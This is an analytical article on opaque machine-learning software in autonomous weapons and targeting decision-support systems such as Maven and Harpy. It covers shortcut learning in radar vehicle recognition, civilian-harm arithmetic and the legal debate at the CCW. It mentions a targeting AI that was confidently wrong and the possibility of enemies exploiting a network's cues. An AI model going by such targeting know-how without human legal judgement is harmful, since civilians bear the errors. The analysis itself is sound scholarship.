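# Opaque AI and the governance of autonomous weapons

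## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and the law of war

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since the late 2010s they have also used artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare attacks, for example by finding vehicles in drone video and suggesting how to strike them. Much of this software is opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other. Many governments and humanitarian organisations cite that opacity when they call for international rules on autonomous weapons, while others reply that the existing law of war covers the problem.

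### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar that the enemy moves around on a truck. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect data over the area. Someone then has to notice an object in the data (detection), work out what it is and whose it is (identification), and choose it as the target, along with a weapon to hit it with (selection). A person with the authority to approve the attack decides whether it may go ahead (approval). Finally, the weapon flies to the truck and explodes (engagement).

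Software can take over much of the targeting process, and automation began with the last step, guiding the weapon to its target. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) traces today's guided missiles back to this torpedo, because in both cases the machine only helps to hit what a person has chosen.

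Detection and identification came next. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies largely on a computer's interpretation of the radar returns. The volume of images created pressure to automate their analysis. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company takes in a single day. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in pictures, can now do the first review of such images and add the first labels. At the selection step, other programs compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.

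Approval differs from the other steps in an attack because a program cannot be held legally responsible for the attack. Automation therefore leaves approval with a person but moves it earlier, to the launch of a weapon into an area. Nobody approves the individual strike. This is why Scharre and Horowitz advise asking which tasks a machine performs before calling it autonomous. A toaster and a landmine both run without a human once someone has set them, but we can't judge the risk of either from that similarity.

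### Remotely piloted weapons, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A pilot and a sensor operator remotely operate the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, according to the 162nd Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. They work from infrared and daylight video, and the aircraft carries a laser that marks the target for guided bombs and missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*. If a Reaper attacked the radar truck in the traditional way, people would find, identify and choose the truck and approve the strike, and software would steer the missile to the laser spot.

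A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or ways of striking them, for a person who decides whether to attack. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. In 2024, one American command fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, see a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let staff question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

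The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched an Iraq war cell that had used more than 2,000, and CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. These figures measure output and staffing, and a strike counts the same towards them whether it is right or wrong. On accuracy, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NGA, the US agency that has produced computer-vision models for Maven, lists improvement to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Maven is also spreading. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

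Harpy is an autonomous Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Its manufacturer, IAI (2025), advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. Forces can launch it without knowing where the target is (IAI, 2025). Its seeker scans for radar transmissions, and Harpy dives on the source when a signal fits its target profile (the set of sensor characteristics that leads a weapon to treat something as a target). The person who launches it knows only the class of target and the area, whereas someone who fires an ordinary homing missile knows which aircraft or ship it is meant for.

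| Step | Reaper | Maven | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | People watch the video | Software marks possible targets | Software picks up a radar signal |
| Identification | People | Software proposes a label and an analyst checks it | Software compares the signal with the target profile |
| Selection | People | A person picks the target; software ranks the weapons | Software |
| Approval | A person, for this target | A person, for this target | A person, before launch, for any matching radar in the area |
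| Engagement | A missile homes on the laser spot | A separate weapon carries out the strike | Harpy dives on the radar |

In engineering terms, a single confirmation can be all that separates a decision-support system (the middle column) from an autonomous weapon. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, relays a Palantir representative's example in which the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that a human remains involved but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds.

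There is also disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous, and negotiators in Geneva are still working on a common description. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses a broad definition that includes landmines, because a mine's sensor triggers the explosion without a human decision at that moment. The definition excludes decision-support systems. Scharre and Horowitz had argued in 2015 that a definition wide enough to cover large numbers of existing weapons would almost certainly be wrong, because it would miss what greater autonomy might bring. One practical advantage of the broad definition is that it lets lawmakers learn from the long and unhappy record of mines.

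### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is the cycle of choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, as a guided missile does. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences, including the American Aegis and Patriot systems. With a human out of the loop, as with Harpy, nobody can monitor the weapon's choices and stop them.

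A human "on the loop" can have very limited control over a weapon. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles or aircraft for a person to track (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Events then move so fast that the supervisor of such a system may be unable to prevent the first mistaken shot, though they can prevent later ones. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, therefore counts a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is limited enough.

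"In the loop" misleads in the opposite direction, because it suggests that someone keeps watch until impact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) places "fire and forget" missiles in this class, though many of them cannot be recalled once they leave the aircraft. Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the American policy on autonomy in weapons, would therefore drop the loop language and speak of human judgement before a weapon's use. He imagines a missile that flies into an area without communications, switches on a computer-vision seeker and looks for a target. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, so in Horowitz's view it differs from today's radar-guided missile only in having a smarter seeker.

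That seems right if the pilot first picked out a particular aircraft and fired so that nothing else would come into the seeker's view, as pilots do with existing missiles that lock on after launch. If the seeker chooses among several aircraft that the pilot never singled out, the weapon is selecting the target, even though a human pulled the trigger. In both cases, the loop terms classify weapons by who chooses the target and who can stop the attack, not by how well that person understands the software.

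### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon, including new ones. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Much of the difficulty for machines is that these circumstances change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is used that way, but a sensor that measures shape and heat may give much the same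 reading before, during and after that use.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack on the radar truck may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded block of flats, even though the truck's signal is identical in both places. The military advantage also varies, since destroying a radar that guards tomorrow's main line of attack is worth more than destroying one on a quiet front.

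Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules. Suppose a bus full of passengers pulls up beside the radar truck after launch. The crew must divert the missile if they still can and the expected harm is now excessive. The ICRC adds that the law may require the attacker to use a different weapon if an autonomous one would rule out such a last-minute change and a feasible alternative would allow it.

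All these duties bind people and states, not machines, so a commander who launches a Harpy can violate the law of war even though the weapon itself cannot. The rule on precautions, for instance, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Delegates in Geneva considered the same point as a possible basis for consensus in their 2020 session, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the talks.

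Because nobody will judge the individual strike, the ICRC concludes that the commander has to judge all possible strikes in advance. That assessment has to cover whatever might trigger a strike, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The conclusion rests partly on the premise that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this. If an attack began only when the weapon found its target, the legal assessment would be required when no human was there to make it.

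### How the subject reached the United Nations

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, and Human Rights Watch published its case against "killer robots" the same year. In 2013 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put the subject on their agenda. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. They held informal meetings of experts in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. By then, according to the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), government experts broadly agreed that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, though the variety of adjectives suggests that they had left much of what this meant unsettled.

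At the end of 2016 the CCW states replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons. In 2018 the group drew up possible principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. By then, proposals for what to do next ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. The CCW states endorsed the principles in 2019, with an addition on human-machine interaction, but the group still could not agree on a policy, according to Digital Watch.

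Much of the early debate concerned weapons that follow rules written by people. The worry was that these weapons would fire without a person deciding on each shot. A speaker from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper, told the 2015 meeting in Geneva that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent", using the chess computer Deep Blue as a comparison (CNAS, 2015). The missile defences of the time fired at whatever met criteria that humans had programmed in advance. An engineer can read a rule such as "engage any object that approaches the ship above a given speed" and work out what would satisfy it.

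Machine learning raised a different concern. A learning system derives its criteria from examples, so nobody writes the rule down and often nobody can state it afterwards. Specialists in AI and robotics joined the discussion at a round table in June 2018, which ICRC (2019) later reported to the expert group, and in 2019 the group listed bias in data sets among the matters it needed to study. The concern also applies to systems that the Geneva talks were not set up to discuss. In Maven, a person approves the strike, which would have met most of the objections of 2013, but the label that person relies on may come from a model whose basis for assigning it no one can inspect.

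## How a targeting system becomes opaque

The software that labels vehicles in a drone's video is usually a neural network, a program that turns the numbers in an image into a score for each possible label. Suppose an army wants a drone that finds armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. No engineer can write down what an armoured vehicle looks like from every height and angle, in every light, with mud or branches on it. The drone's makers therefore gather thousands of aerial images, people label each vehicle "armoured" or "civilian", and a training program adjusts the network to tell the two apart.

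### From labelled images to a target profile

To a computer, a picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a number for brightness. A small 128-by-128 picture contains 16,384 of these numbers. The network multiplies them by its parameters, which are also numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. The last layer produces two scores, one for each label. Before training, the parameters are random, so the scores are useless.

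Training repeats a short cycle. The program compares the scores with the human label and calculates the error. For every parameter, it works out how much the error would change if that parameter went up slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × (change in error ÷ change in parameter)

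In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used a refined version of this rule to train a network on radar images of military vehicles. The program went through the images 30 times, 128 at a time, with an initial step size of 0.0001.

When training stops, the drone's target profile is whatever arrangement of pixels pushes the "armoured" score high enough. Engineers can print out every parameter, but no single one means "turret", because each contributes to the scores of many different images. There are also a great many parameters. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks for recognising military vehicles, which ranged from 300,000 to 28 million parameters.

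Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a person could follow its workings but lacks the training, or if it has too many parts to go through. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it. They conclude that virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle is less secure, since researchers have methods that recover some of the reasons for a network's outputs, but opacity in practice is enough to prevent a soldier from understanding the system. Secrecy is a separate problem, because the example drone would still be opaque if an army published every one of its parameters.

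The person who launches such a weapon can therefore describe its target profile only loosely. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*, from the British organisation Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) discuss a system trained to recognise tanks. Its user can say that it will attack "things that look like tanks", but not which features the software uses to classify something as a tank.

### Learning the wrong cue

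Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error, even one unrelated to the target. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, describes a hypothetical system trained to recognise fighters with rifles. If the pattern it learns is a person holding a long, thin object, a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch also matches. A system trained on military trucks under snow might attack a civilian truck under a white sheet. Either system could score perfectly in training if the training images included no umbrellas or white sheets.

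Those cases are hypothetical, but researchers have measured the same fault in radar images. For more than 25 years they have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but grass reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and moisture, so the ground looks slightly different around each kind of vehicle. The ground around each kind also looks much the same in the training and test images, so a network can score well by recognising the grass instead of the vehicle.

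Li and colleagues measured how much eight networks relied on the background of an image. They divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the background, and calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure of contribution from game theory. The calculation starts with all three regions blanked out and restores them one at a time, in every possible order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the correct label's score when that region is restored. The background supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, depending on the network. The network at 50% took only 27% from the vehicle and had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. In the smallest network, restoring the vehicle lowered the correct label's score on average for four of the ten vehicles.

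Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Because Shaya trained these networks on backgrounds alone, the figures show how much information the background contains, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. Together with the Shapley values, though, they make it hard to treat a 99% score on MSTAR as proof that a network recognises vehicles.

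### Accuracy in new conditions

A wrong cue does little harm while the surroundings stay the same. Shaya also trained networks on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in a factory, a town and woodland.

| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

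Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors there. But most of the drop in accuracy remained, which suggests the network had also learned features of the vehicles themselves that did not carry over.

Accuracy also depends on the angle at which the radar points down. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. The networks had to tell apart 40 models of car, van and truck, which is harder than telling tanks from cars, so these percentages do not predict how a weapon would perform. But they show that a change that seems minor to a person can greatly reduce a network's accuracy.

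According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program in 2021 that recognised a surface-to-surface missile well under ideal conditions but failed when the sensor and the angle changed. The program was right about 25% of the time but rated its confidence at 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, a remark Military Times repeated in 2026. A system that reported low confidence in unfamiliar conditions would at least give its users a warning.

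Some field results are better. When Project Maven first sent its software to the Middle East, at the end of 2017, it identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But accuracy in the field can gradually decline. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this decline, known as drift, among the risks of military AI.

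### Why engineers retrain the network

If a missile defence fires at the wrong object because its speed threshold is too low, an engineer can raise the threshold and work out what else the change will affect. The example drone has no equivalent line of code to correct. If it mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, its engineers collect pictures of tractors, label them "civilian" and train it again. 한겨레21 describes this as retraining on better data and hoping for a better result.

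Engineers can choose new data to try to correct a particular fault. Li and colleagues suspected that networks were using the difference in brightness between each vehicle and the ground, so they altered the images until that difference no longer indicated the type of vehicle. The background then contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

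More data does not reliably fix the fault either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network on whole images from familiar scenes, but 4 to 6 points more accurate when the vehicle was removed. This means it had become better at using the background, which the standard scores alone would not have shown.

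Retraining can also create new faults, because it shifts parameters that affect every label. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained without images from within 45 degrees of the test angle were right 22.4% of the time. When Shaya added images at the test angle for all but a few types of vehicle, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to types it now had pictures of. An army that added images of enemy tanks, but none of the local farm machinery, could make its software more likely to label a combine harvester as a tank.

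Each new version of a targeting system needs to be checked from scratch. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so they can replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### Language models that summarise and rank

Militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Early ones relied on large decision trees, so a planner could trace a recommendation back through a series of questions and answers. Newer ones learn from data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Companies now advertise large language models that write briefings, draft reports and explain developments to analysts. These models are neural networks trained on text, and Wood and Rebera class them as opaque both in practice and in principle.

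An analyst can check a vision network's label against the picture, but to check a summary of 200 intelligence reports, the analyst would have to read all 200, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are especially hard to notice. With a ranked list of targets, the analyst may not know whether a building came first because of strong evidence or because several reports repeated the same rumour. If asked, the model can generate a reason, but it may not match what produced the ranking.

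After an American strike hit a school during the 2026 war in Iran, The Decoder reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one of them as a school. It linked the failure to ageing databases. With an ordinary data fault like this, investigators can find the note and work out why it never reached the people planning the strike. If a language model had read the note and left it out of a summary, investigators could confirm the omission if someone had kept the records, but they probably couldn't explain it.

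There is little public evidence on how well language models do this work. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* (2026), a think-tank paper, cites preliminary evidence that the models give overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations. The speed of AI planning tools in general is better documented. In DASH-2, a US exercise covered by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's summary of the Breaking Defense story.

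### Opacity without unpredictability, and the reverse

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes opacity from unpredictability, which people often conflate. An AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can tell why it behaves as it does.

The MSTAR networks are opaque but predictable, within limits. A researcher who gives them more images from the same collection can expect nearly all the answers to be right, without knowing what those answers depend on. Militaries hope to benefit from this predictability by giving AI narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that people doing such tasks still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, and can check them.

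A system can also be easy to understand but hard to predict. Anyone can understand a landmine's pressure plate, but the soldier who buries the mine cannot tell who will step on it. Arguably only the mine's surroundings are unpredictable, whereas a swarm of drones can itself behave unpredictably. Each drone might follow a short, readable rule, such as "turn towards any neighbour that has found a target", and one false detection could still draw in the whole group. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn of such feedback loops between systems. They add that a machine's predictability and understandability depend on who is using it and where. The example drone will be more predictable to its engineers over an empty desert than to a new operator over a town.

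One reason opacity matters, even in a weapon that reliably hits the right targets, is that it hides the point at which the reliability ends. The 99% scores on MSTAR, for example, depended partly on grass, but this could not be seen from the scores themselves. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* (2021), an article on a later report by Holland Michel, describes a hypothetical infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. If that error never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will happen, but not which ones.

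### The example drone's expected errors

Suppose the example drone now searches an area that contains 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles. It flags 95% of the armoured vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. On average, one search produces:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- wrong flags: 0.02 × 490 = 9.8
- civilian share of all flags: 9.8 ÷ (9.5 + 9.8) = 51%

The drone classifies 98% of the 500 vehicles correctly, yet about half of those it flags are civilian. This is because of the base rate, or how common each kind of vehicle is in the area. Civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces about as many wrong flags as correct ones. Over a battlefield with 250 vehicles of each kind, the same drone would make on average 237.5 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so only 2% of its flags would be civilian. These shares are the same whether the drone attacks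 what it flags or sends a picture to a person, and a commander cannot work them out from the error rates alone.

A readable rule with the same error rates would do just as badly in this calculation. Opacity matters because the commander has to rely on the 2% rate, which takes many test images to measure and holds only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose the network has learned to look for any long object on top of a vehicle, rather than a gun. In a town full of builders' vans carrying ladders and pipes, the rate might rise to 6%. The drone would then make 29.4 wrong flags, and three-quarters of everything it flagged would be civilian. A commander who knew that the network relied on this cue could keep the drone away from that town.

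## The argument from opacity to legal limits

The legal case against opaque autonomous weapons starts from the duties of the person who launches an attack. It has four steps:

1. An attack is lawful only if a person has judged its expected effects beforehand.
2. Nobody can judge those effects without foreseeing, at least roughly, what the weapon will do.
3. Some autonomous weapons are so opaque that their users cannot foresee this.
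4. It is therefore unlawful to use them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but much depends on what "roughly" means. Artillery is not unlawful merely because its crews do not know exactly where each shell will land. The dispute is over how much foresight the law requires, and whether a commander can have that much without understanding how the weapon picks its targets.

### The Red Cross case for a ban

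From 2015 the ICRC called for international limits on autonomous weapons but left open whether they should be legally binding. In May 2021 it recommended several new legally binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" (ICRC, 2021).

The argument involves two separate sources of unpredictability. The first affects every autonomous weapon, because the person who activates it does not choose the particular target, time or place. This uncertainty grows when the weapon searches for longer or over a larger or busier area. The second is the opacity of machine-learning software, which is present wherever an army uses the weapon.

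The ICRC derives the ban from a much older rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. The rule prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". A soldier who shoots through a wall without knowing who is behind it has not directed the shot at an enemy, even if it hits one.

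That rule covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning they cannot comply with the law in their normal or expected circumstances of use. A second rule covers indiscriminate attacks, which can involve any weapon. The ICRC gives two examples. In one, a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to set it off. In the other, the commander does not know whether anything besides military vehicles could set it off. Opacity matters mainly in the second example, because the first commander already knows enough to call off the attack.

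The ICRC asks for a fairly practical understanding of a weapon's sensors, target profile and possible errors, and of the ways an enemy might deceive it. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where a crew needs to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because false signals can defeat the first and smoke can defeat the second. The crew needs to know what can fool the bomb, but not how its guidance chip works. With a neural network, often nobody knows what can fool it. Researchers used the MSTAR radar images for years before anyone measured how much the networks relied on the grass.

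An opaque system may still be predictable, so it matters whether the ban would cover a weapon that its users can predict but not explain. This is unclear from the 2021 wording, which could ban weapons that fail any one of the three tests or only those that fail all of them. Users need to predict a weapon's behaviour to direct it and limit its effects. According to the ICRC, they also need to explain it so that someone can establish why it struck a particular person or object and hold any offender to account. The rule on indiscriminate weapons therefore supports banning weapons that users cannot predict, but a ban on predictable weapons that nobody can explain would have to rest on accountability.

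The expert group's draft text put these ideas in separate clauses. One banned the use of weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and the other called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) that the two clauses together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The group left both clauses out of its final report in September.

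### How much foresight the law requires

Israel disputed the first premise at the group's final session. A draft sentence would have let humans control a weapon indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Israeli delegation replied that humanitarian law does not require a human determination. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than how people reach it.

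Outcomes alone don't determine whether an attack was lawful, though. Suppose a commander fires a rocket into a crowded town without aiming at anything, and it lands on an ammunition store that nobody knew was there. The rocket has hit a lawful target, but the attack was still indiscriminate. Proportionality also concerns the harm an attacker expects, which someone has to estimate before the attack. The British delegation made this point about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. Israel has not joined that treaty, but proportionality is also part of customary law.

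Israel argued more persuasively that people can exercise judgement early, when they design a system, set its limits and plan a mission. The ICRC largely agrees, since it places the legal assessment before activation. It told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, only control over its effects in a specific attack. The first premise holds if it allows for judgement made in advance. For example, a ship's captain can judge beforehand that it is lawful to switch on a missile defence in the open sea, without then judging each missile it shoots at.

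Israel challenged the second premise on 2 September, when it asked the group to remove "anticipate" from the proposed ban and keep only "limit", according to 한겨레21. Its delegation argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, based on the information available before an attack. On this view, lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the effects of the weapon itself, because unexpected things often happen in battle.

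This point has considerable merit, because the law judges commanders by what they knew or could reasonably have found out, not by hindsight. A commander who launches a well-tested guided bomb has not necessarily broken the law if a hidden fault sends it into a market. Although Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in a neighbouring clause, it told the group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction".

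Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, addressed the wider objection that predictability has no basis in existing law, though it did not name Israel. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation conceded that no humanitarian treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality "presume the ability to foresee the effects of attacks".

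Utrecht is right, because nobody can estimate the harm from an attack using information about the surroundings alone. If a bus full of passengers stands near the radar truck, the expected harm depends on whether the weapon will hit the truck or might hit the bus. A reasonable assessment of the harm therefore includes a reasonable assessment of the weapon. Israel's argument shows that the foresight need not be perfect, but hardly anyone had claimed otherwise. When Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. Australia said a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

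The two sides still disagree about a commander who makes every reasonable effort but cannot find out what a weapon will do. If that effort is enough, opacity makes the duty easier to meet, because a diligent commander has less to discover. Pakistan's delegation raised a similar problem about control. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, and warned that a careful commander might satisfy a duty of care "whatever the system was capable of". The duty to take precautions offers a solution, because a commander who cannot learn what one weapon will do can often use another or call off the attack.

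The United States objected instead that the foreseeability clause duplicated a more general clause requiring lawful use. This fits poorly with Israel's objection, since the clause is redundant only if existing law already requires foresight. Austria saw the overlap as a reason to accept the clause. The ICRC argues that spelling out what the law already implies would give developers and users clarity. The ICRC (2026) also points to exploding bullets, which states restricted in 1868, and blinding lasers as cases where states acted before a weapon came into wide use.

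### Measured reliability

A critic could also accept both legal premises and deny that opacity prevents foresight. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works, because trials have shown what it does. An army might likewise test a targeting network on thousands of vehicles, measure its errors and use the results to estimate civilian harm, so that a commander would know what to expect without knowing why the network behaves as it does.

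The ICRC doubts that such estimates are enough, at least for complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many drones. Predictions about these swarms would have to rest on probability distributions, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. If this were an objection to all probabilistic predictions, it would rule out too much, including artillery, because gunners also know the scatter of their shells only as a distribution.

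The difference lies in what the probabilities depend on. Shells scatter because of wind, propellant and wear in the barrel, and gunners can measure or allow for all of these before they fire. The errors of a neural network may depend on a cue that nobody has identified, in which case nobody knows what to measure. Suppose tests show that the example drone wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, but its engineers can say only that the rate somewhere new could be anything from 0.2% to 6%. If the drone still finds 95% of the armoured vehicles and attacks everything it flags, civilians would make up the following share of the vehicles it attacks:

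| Vehicles in the area | Civilian share at a 0.2% error rate | Civilian share at a 6% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Town: 10 armoured, 490 civilian | 9% | 76% |
| Battlefield: 250 armoured, 250 civilian | 0.2% | 6% |
| Desert: 10 armoured, no civilian | 0% | 0% |

In the town, the commander cannot tell whether the drone would attack mostly armoured vehicles or mostly civilian ones. In the desert, the same uncertainty poses no risk to civilian vehicles, because there are none. A person can therefore foresee enough to use an opaque weapon lawfully in one place but not in another. This is why the ICRC also proposes limits on targets, areas and time. This difference between places also makes the case against particular attacks stronger than the case against opaque weapons as a class. To show that the example drone is indiscriminate by nature, one would have to show that its normal use includes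 places like the town.

Weapons differ from medicines in two further ways. First, they are used against an enemy, who may discover what a network relies on and use it to draw fire onto civilians. Second, some weapons might go on learning after launch. The version that attacks would then differ from the version that engineers tested, so the test results might no longer apply. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that keep learning, and measured reliability does the least to address its concern about them.

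### Human soldiers as black boxes

Human soldiers are opaque too. No officer can inspect the brain of a soldier at a checkpoint to find out what will make that soldier fire. People often give mistaken accounts of their own reasons, and frightened or exhausted soldiers sometimes shoot civilians. The objection is that if opacity made a weapon unlawful, it would also be unlawful to arm a soldier.

This is a good objection to any demand for a complete account of how a weapon reaches its results, since nobody can give such an account of a person. But a commander knows a great deal about soldiers in general. Fear, poor light and lack of sleep make them worse at identifying targets, and armies have long experience of all three. A network's errors can be much stranger. For example, a network trained to recognise tanks might learn to respond to the grass around them instead, which is not a concern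 with a soldier. Every copy of a network also has the same faults, so a thousand drones running the same software might all make the same odd mistake on the same morning, which a thousand soldiers are unlikely to do.

The reasons people give are also useful in practice, even when they are incomplete. A soldier who claims to fire only at people carrying rifles has stated a rule. An officer can check later shootings against it, and the soldier has a reason to stick to it. A language model's explanation of one ranking need not affect how it produces the next one.

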